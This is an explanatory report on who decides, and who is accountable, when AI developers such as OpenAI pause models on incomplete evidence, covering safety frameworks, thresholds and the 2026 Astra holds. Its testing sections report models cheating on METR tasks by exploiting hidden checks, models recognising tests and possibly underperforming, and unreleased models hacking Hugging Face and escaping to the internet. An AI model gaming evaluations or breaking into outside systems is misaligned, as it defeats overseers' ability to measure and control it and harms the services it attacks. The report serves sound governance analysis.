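# Who decides to pause an AI deployment on incomplete evidence, and who answers for it

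## What is being decided, and how much is known at the time?

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, a pause is a company's decision to stop or postpone the training, internal use or release of a model because the model might be dangerous. The question arises mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT handles such risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When a company decides whether to pause, it usually has test results that do not settle whether the model is too dangerous to continue with. It can measure the time and income it loses by pausing, but it may never learn whether the pause prevented any harm.

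### Where a company can stop, and what stopping costs

The first stage is training, when a company runs data through a model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Customers don't notice a pause at this stage, but it leaves the chips idle or moves them to other work, and it delays every product that was to build on the model. OpenAI's rules call for security against theft while a dangerous model is still in development, but they require safeguards against the other risks at that stage only for models at the higher of its two danger levels.

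Internal use comes next, sometimes well before release. Staff use the new model on the company's own code and research, so a pause here takes the best available tool away from the people building the next model. Less obviously, it also stops the company from collecting records of how the model behaves at work, which are part of the evidence that a later release depends on.

A pause in release is the kind the public hears about. By then the company has paid to train the model but earns nothing from it during the pause, and a rival may reach the same customers first.

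A company has less drastic options than full release or no release. In a restricted release, it gives the model only to selected users or blocks some of its abilities. OpenAI blocked some abilities in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code by itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the technical report that came with the launch, the company switched off the memory feature and limited network access from the command line because hidden instructions on a web page might otherwise trick the agent into leaking private data. Such restrictions make the product less useful. A company can also postpone the launch to a set date to allow time for another test. Withdrawing a model already in use disrupts customers who have built their own products on it. Withdrawal doesn't work if the company has published the model's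 weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

How disruptive a pause is depends partly on how early the company prepared for it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that before the final training run, a developer can work out its danger scenarios, its limits and the protections it will probably need, leaving only measurement and open-ended probing for the end. A company that skips this work may have to hold back a finished model while it designs safeguards.

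### From threshold to residual risk

Many developers have written down how they plan to make these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing and handling severe risks from a company's most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve of these frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six do both, and only Cohere's does neither.

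OpenAI's rules on biology show how the parts of a framework fit together. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the company must add protection. OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The next level up, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, such as limiting access, monitoring use or training the model to refuse. A High model must have effective safeguards before release. Whoever approves the release accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

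US regulators set a numerical limit on acceptable risk in aviation, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues cite that figure and wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer had set an explicit limit of this kind. OpenAI asks that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a person has to judge what is sufficient. Accountability means that this person must explain the judgement to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

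### Why the evidence is incomplete on the day

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Executives at an AI company face the same dilemma and have a launch date to meet.

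Some of the difficulty is that completing a task proves a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Better instructions, extra training, longer running time or helper software around the model (called scaffolding) may later bring out the ability. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tries to get closer to the model's full ability by testing a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolding it has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that, for this programming model of February 2026, the company also counted the remaining refusals as successes so that it would not mistake caution for inability.

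A score can also overstate a model's ability. ChatGPT agent could browse the web, so it could look up answers to questions meant to test its reasoning. Mishaps during testing can distort scores too. The agent apparently changed while SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, was testing it. On two of the question sets, it stopped making long searches and answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below those of an older model, o3.

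Testing a model quickly means testing it less thoroughly. The automated tests that every covered OpenAI model must take before release measure proxies, such as how well it answers questions about failed laboratory procedures. Each test has a preset score that serves as a warning sign. Slower studies, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", check whether the proxy results mean what they seem to mean. Even these can be brief. For ChatGPT agent, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help graduate students and researchers considerably. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The study gave OpenAI experts' guesses about what a novice might achieve in a laboratory.

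*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

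Those numbers are too small to show that there is no danger. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. The chatbots could therefore lower a novice's success by a quarter or raise it more than two and a half times, though the statistical model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. Executives could use the same paper to argue for release, by quoting the completion rates, or for caution, by quoting the upper estimate of 2.62.

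The timing of the result matters as much as the width of the interval. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it about six months later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, three weeks into the trial. It therefore had to decide whether the agent crossed a threshold defined by help to novices before the best available study of that question had finished. By the time the result was published, developers had moved on to newer models. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

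Tests also become too easy, and a test that every model passes can't be used to compare models. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score in six of eight categories on OpenAI's older set of prohibited requests. The company concluded that the set no longer gave a useful signal, and it had a harder one ready. But after a test is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with those of earlier models. When OpenAI renewed its hacking challenges for the same launch, scores were roughly 30–50% lower for reasons unrelated to the models, and it had to rerun two older models to get a baseline.

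Every evaluation also assumes that a model behaves the same under test as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish tests from real use in the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. A model that can detect a test might behave well because it is being tested, behave badly because it recognizes that nothing real is at stake, or deliberately underperform on tests of ability.

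Whether models act on this recognition is less clear. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise a test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Still, the doubt alone can leave decision-makers with less evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. The model had remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator thought its own results were unreliable. The people deciding about the model must then choose how to interpret the lack of an assessment, which does not show whether the model is misaligned.

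Cheating can spoil a measurement just as thoroughly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's suite as over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model used exploits in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

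METR normally counts a cheated task as a failure, which puts the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the cheated runs count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time human work because the excluded runs included all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR had put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

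METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which means roughly that a model could do AI research without people. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on extrapolating the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the test built for the purpose contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on its confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusion after OpenAI's review, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

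METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably catch worse behavior. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. On that view, a clean record may call for even more caution than a bad one, which makes it hard to name a test result that would reassure anyone.

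### What "cannot rule out" means

When the evidence shows neither that a model has the ability in question nor that it lacks it, companies' standard phrase is that they "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed a threshold. This is a weaker claim than saying that it has. But the rules attach consequences only to being above or below the threshold, so an undecided model has to be treated as one or the other. Classifying a model as dangerous as a precaution means treating it as above the threshold until someone shows that it is below.

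OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been just below the threshold, and each gain since then looked minor by itself. OpenAI reasoned that a series of such gains could take a model past the threshold without the crossing being obvious at any one release. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought that launching without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way a few weeks later, and Anthropic had already put precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that "multiple" companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons.

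One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026 as its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and identified skills that each had required: discovering advanced ways to break into software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It had a test for each skill. A model that lacks any of these skills cannot be High, so failing one test is enough to rule it out, and OpenAI's earlier models had all failed at least one. Passing every test does not prove that a model is High, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and one of the benchmarks covers only web applications. OpenAI calls success on the full set "necessary but not sufficient" for the High label. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test, so the company had no remaining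 basis for ruling out that label.

A failed test clears a model only if failure shows inability, but OpenAI itself treats a score as a lower bound, so one of the earlier models might have passed with better scaffolding. The margins can also be thin. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark that OpenAI ties to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%, though OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 challenges.

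Precaution was only a small burden for OpenAI here. The launch went ahead, with a model trained to refuse plainly malicious requests and automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of use, according to *Cyber Safety*, its notice to developers. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends that other developers follow the approach taken with ChatGPT agent. The argument against this approach is that it makes the "High" label less informative, because the label now covers both models that have shown a dangerous ability and models in which nobody could rule one out. The second group will grow as test suites run out of hard tasks.

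Caution is far more disruptive at the next level, Critical. OpenAI's 2025 rules require it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so if it cannot rule out that a model is Critical, it may have to delay training as well as launch. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule this out for its unreleased model Astra.

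## Who must be involved under the companies' written rules?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone they have chosen, makes the decision about a model like Astra. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence first, and the board of directors can intervene afterwards. Each has a different decision right, which is a formal power to recommend, decide, be consulted on, review or reverse a decision. Other developers divide these powers differently, and some don't name a decider.

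### One decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that go substantially beyond existing ones, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and major changes in how an existing model is used, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides. The SAG also approves the threat models, OpenAI's accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm.

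The company first runs its automated tests on a covered model. Staff then compile a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to read them, and submit it to the SAG. The framework doesn't name the staff who write this report, and their place in the company came into dispute in August 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. A spokesperson denied this. According to OpenAI, its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people handle different risks, so someone above them has to combine the findings.

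The SAG can respond to the Capabilities Report in three ways:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one, if the automated scores stayed below their preset warning levels, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive, the slower kind of study, if it needs more evidence.

OpenAI writes that this finding reflects not only the scores but also "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes evidence about how sound the tests are. This allows the SAG to treat a model as High without proof, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. The SAG could also discount a worrying score because it distrusts the test. Two careful groups could therefore read the same report and reach opposite findings while both following the rules.

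If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff can start on the safeguards before the SAG makes a finding. The SAG also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

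The SAG then has three more options. It can recommend release because it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. The options don't include a plain recommendation against release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the same range, from approval to "further evaluation or stronger protections". A request for more tests or stronger safeguards can still delay a launch until the work is done.

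OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If a restricted release would be as safe as a pause, the SAG should recommend the restricted release. That is reasonable when the SAG knows how well the restriction works. When the evidence is incomplete, the SAG may have to choose without knowing this, and the instruction favours the restricted release.

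### The chief executive and the board

The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't block a launch by withholding its advice or asking for another study.

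Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. It also means that a member who keeps recommending that leadership delay its launches depends on leadership for reappointment.

This arrangement lets a single decider act quickly when a problem comes to light, and that person can't spread the blame across a committee. But the SAG has no veto, so it has only as much influence as the chief executive chooses to give it. It can still be powerful if other people would find out that it had been overruled and the chief executive would be embarrassed.

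At OpenAI, that would most likely be the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company. Appendix B gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports from leadership, but the full board holds the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 lets the committee itself require safeguards, up to halting a release.

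Under Appendix B, leadership doesn't need the committee's consent before a launch and has no explicit duty to notify the committee. The board might therefore use its power only after customers have the model, when withdrawing it is disruptive or, if the weights have been published, impossible.

The framework allows OpenAI to ask the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model has changed. The SAG's chair also coordinates any immediate response with leadership. The chair has no stated power to stop a model alone, and the framework sets no time limit for the urgent processing or the immediate response.

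### Who else gets to know

OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to track and investigate.

For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. It may shorten or black out parts of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. The framework does not commit OpenAI to explaining why it held a model back, so a pause can leave less on the public record than a launch.

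Outside experts take part by invitation. The SAG may ask them for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI will arrange outside tests of a model's abilities if it thinks the release warrants them and if such tests are available and feasible. Outside testers can therefore influence a decision, but OpenAI does not have to wait for them before making it.

### Who can change the rules

Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process as a release. The SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that govern their own decisions, unless the board intervenes. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

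OpenAI can also lower its requirements without rewriting the framework if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The clause doesn't name a person or group to make these judgements. Since leadership makes all final decisions, they presumably fall to the chief executive, who is also under the most pressure from the rival's launch.

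OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's announcement. The newer document refers to that framework's Appendix B for details of who decides on a release.

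It covers the risk of smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI moved out of the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025.

Three of its provisions bear on who must be involved:

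- OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate".
- OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee these risks for European purposes, but the document gives them no explicit power to halt a release.
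- The SAG, several senior officers and executive leadership may propose changes to the document, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

The written justification is the most useful of these for judging a decision later. If OpenAI records in advance what would prove its reasoning wrong, a reviewer can check whether that happened. Without that record, the reviewer has to reconstruct what the company believed at the time.

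### What became of the August 2026 rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) connects the decision with models that were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Much of the text dates from 2023, when those thresholds were hypothetical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points to a second cause, a test in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

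No new version had turned up by 18 November 2026, so the roles in version 2 still appear to be in force. OpenAI's posts from the autumn are consistent with this. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Such a rule would create a decision point during training, whereas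 version 2 focuses on release for all but the most dangerous models.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes part of this change as already in place. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which keeps both bodies involved but gives neither the final decision. Version 2, by contrast, makes the SAG responsible for assessing every covered release. The word "may" could mean that some decisions now pass without the SAG, or only that the company now holds many more reviews than the SAG needs to see.

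The timing matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected, though it did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had a practical reason to expect this, because the framework gives examples of adequate safeguards for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be specified later. With Astra, OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguard standard for Critical models while deciding whether its own model met it.

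### Anthropic's two deciders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out the policy. Before they decided, staff wrote a Capability Report on whether a model had reached a threshold and, if it had, a Safeguards Report on the protections. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with a rewrite that dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

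Before acting on a decision to go ahead, the two had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the underlying report and any feedback from inside or outside the company. This is a firmer duty than the "visibility" that OpenAI's committee gets, because it applied before the launch and covered the evidence as well as the decision. But the policy did not require the board or the trust to agree.

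The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. This gives the trust considerable power over who runs the company but little over any single release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, leadership can approve such changes itself.

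The Responsible Scaling Officer had several jobs that can conflict. The officer approved training and release decisions, settled how to interpret the policy, and received staff reports of possible breaches. Staff could report anonymously, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct could go to a board member. It makes sense for an officer who knows the policy well to interpret it, but that officer may find it hard to investigate whether a release they approved broke the policy.

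### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies mostly assign decisions to groups or job ranks. The descriptions below are based on 2025 texts, and later revisions may have reassigned some roles.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a safety case for any model that had reached one of the company's capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Google could make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" judged that case adequate. The framework named three councils that might approve a plan for responding to a dangerous ability, including the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, but did not specify which council handled which decision. Google revised the framework in September 2025.

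Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, research or product teams review the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other disciplines as needed. A "leadership team" can then approve the release, ask for more testing or information, or require more safeguards. Meta does not give the job titles of this team's members.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, specifies more exactly what the decision-maker receives. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to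 find out what the model can do, so they are answerable for the quality of the evidence as well as for the decision.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 takes a different approach. The company intends to appoint a "risk owner" for each area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, who is responsible for reducing that risk. This tells staff whom to approach about a danger. It doesn't establish who decides on a release when the owner of one risk objects and everyone else is satisfied.

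The table compares the powers that each text explicitly gives. A company's board normally also has general authority over its executives, and Microsoft's framework refers to board oversight in that broad sense.

| Company and version | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Must be told | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, team not named | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" | Board |
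| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Staff | No separate adviser; internal and outside reviewers comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before going ahead | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (revised September 2025) | Staff, through a safety case | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance body | Not specified; Google aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Not specified |
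| Meta, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Research or product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | Staff, in a written recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Risk owners manage each risk | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

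### Votes, deadlines and disagreements

The frameworks specify who takes part much more clearly than how to resolve disagreements. OpenAI's SAG has no voting rule, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs. If seven members wanted a pause and the chair did not, the chair's view could become the SAG's recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two decision-makers but no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The policy could be read cautiously as requiring both to agree before a release, but it had no explicit requirement to that effect.

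OpenAI also doesn't promise to record dissent. It promises to document the SAG's "decision and reasoning", which could mean a full account of the argument or a few lines supporting the chair's conclusion. If the minority's reasons are missing, a later reviewer can't tell whether the group overlooked a danger or discussed it and judged it small. The *Preparedness Framework* has no equivalent rule for leadership, so the chief executive could reject a recommendation without writing down why.

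The rules also lack time limits where they would matter most, in the review before a launch. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives OpenAI 30 days to publish a material change to that document, and the company must decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. But the *Preparedness Framework* sets no minimum time for the SAG to study a report before a launch, so the SAG could receive a long report the evening before and still formally have had its chance to advise. The framework sets no maximum either, but its ban on filibusters means that only the SAG loses its say if it takes too long.

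Appendix B implies that the chief executive has the final say when he or she disagrees with the SAG, and any organisation needs someone who can settle disagreements. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the Safety and Security Committee about the disagreement. The committee can demand reports, but it may not know there is a disagreement to ask about. A duty to notify the committee whenever leadership rejects the SAG's advice would leave the decision with the chief executive and give the board a chance to use its power to reverse that decision before the model is in use.

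## How did OpenAI decide to hold back Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back work on its most capable models four times. Under its rules, the chief executive or a designee makes such decisions after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In its two main posts about Astra, OpenAI refers to the decision-maker only as "we" and mentions neither the SAG nor any individual.

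| Decision | What stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | OpenAI moved each job to a more secure environment |
| Training pause, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks passed; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
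| 20 September: a model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI repaired its defences and restarted on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | The release planned for October | Nothing; OpenAI hopes to build later models from the same base |

Employees interviewed for a New York Times investigation said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). This doesn't establish who made any of the four decisions, since stopping a major training run or a launch is hardly a day-to-day matter.

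The reporters also saw emails from two employees who had warned top executives, months before the summer's incidents, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new protections afterward. If they are right, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to slow down in early 2026 had to persuade executives who were trying to meet a release schedule.

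### Restrictions on Astra from 7 August

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first paused some internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided job by job what could resume.

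Astra was not involved in that incident. But on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The August post doesn't include the test results behind this conclusion.

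OpenAI then applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra and all other cybersecurity work. Some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the requirements and continued. On 18 August, OpenAI had still not moved "a significant number" of waiting jobs to more secure environments, and it was giving priority to safety research. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and testing.

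Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had already made clear that it would eventually release Astra, so it was deciding when and under what protections to do so, while the evidence about the danger was still preliminary.

OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a sum or a number of days. Its only figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity and continues to do so after a pause ends. OpenAI has not published how many Astra jobs it stopped or the launch date it originally planned, so outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay.

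### The two-week pause in training

In its August post, OpenAI also disclosed a broader two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Models often have access to tools during reinforcement learning, so they can do real damage before release.

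OpenAI didn't give the dates of the two-week pause. If it was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, it began no later than 4 August, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, which fits that order. The company was responding to a demonstrated failure of its own security, and such a pause may have been easier to defend internally than one over a test result that might turn out to be wrong.

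Fortune reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, along with other research and work on products for customers. OpenAI could therefore keep earning money from its existing models.

OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August, it wrote that it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its makers intend. It restarted the large run on 28 August "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". In its account of the restart, OpenAI doesn't connect the decision with any result from the smaller runs or say what it had learned about the model in the meantime. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

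Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that developers should focus on giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than on the length of the delay. By that test, two weeks could be ample or far too short. Axios also noted that several safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, so OpenAI had lost some of the people best placed to judge whether it had taken enough time.

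OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay may be a large cost, but it can't be attributed to any one of the pauses.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra's development but did not halt it. Whether that broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect and what is needed to lift it.

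The instruction applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached it. When OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated them as High straight away. If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical straight away, the halt would have begun on 7 August and stopped all further training of the company's next flagship. Instead, OpenAI waited 25 days to apply the label.

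In OpenAI's defence, the August restrictions match fairly well with a separate passage in the framework, on models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level. The passage requires OpenAI to treat these models with "extreme caution" and add safeguards during development, but it doesn't require a halt.

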